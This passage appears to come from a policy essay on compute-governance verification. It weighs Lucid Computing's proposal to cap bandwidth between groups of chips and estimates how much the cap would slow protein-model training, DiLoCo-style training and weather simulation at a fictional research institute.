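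Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a stricter arrangement for groups of 72 chips. Each group could exchange at most 125 megabytes a second with the outside, and a router would send every request to a random group, so one group could not address another. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long. That estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and the company has not yet built the system or tested it against attacks.

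Such limits would affect scientists differently depending on their work. The fictional institute's 1,024 H100s would form eight groups of 128. If the model trained on 4 million tokens per step, each of the 500,000 steps would take 1.2 seconds on the unrestricted cluster. The gradients for 20 billion parameters total 40 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them at 125 megabytes a second would add more than five minutes to every step, so training would take about five years instead of a week.

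The institute would do better to train the model inside one group, which has plenty of memory for it. This would take 55 days, while the other seven groups could run trials. A delay of seven weeks is annoying but bearable for a protein model, but a model the size of Evo 2 would take about 17 months. Anyone could train a language model of the same size in one group just as quickly, so even with the limits, the inspector would still have to check what each group trained. Lucid Computing likewise aims its design at models larger than a group can serve, not at smaller training runs or fine-tuning.

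DiLoCo would weaken the limit further. If the institute's eight groups combined results every 500 steps, they would need only 1,000 exchanges, which would add about four days at 125 megabytes a second or 15 months at one megabyte a second. The random router might prevent this by sending the updates to the wrong groups, but it would also stop groups from cooperating on permitted science.

Weather simulation would slow down the most. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it, but the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose eight groups of chips share a simulation of the whole Earth with points one kilometre apart, 100 levels of height and ten 64-bit numbers at each point. Each group would simulate a region about 8,000 kilometres across and send roughly 256 megabytes from its edges at every step. With ten-second steps, sending the data for one simulated day would take almost five hours at 125 megabytes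 a second and 26 days at one megabyte a second, which is too slow for forecasting.

Lucid Computing also expects its design to disrupt research that relies on interactive debugging, custom code or direct access to stored data, all of which are common in scientific computing. A supercomputing centre could instead restrict most of its chips and leave one section fully connected for simulations and large scientific models. Or the inspector could lift the limits for a booked period and examine every job that ran during that time. ORBIT's largest training run needed all of Frontier for about two hours, so the booking could be short for some projects.
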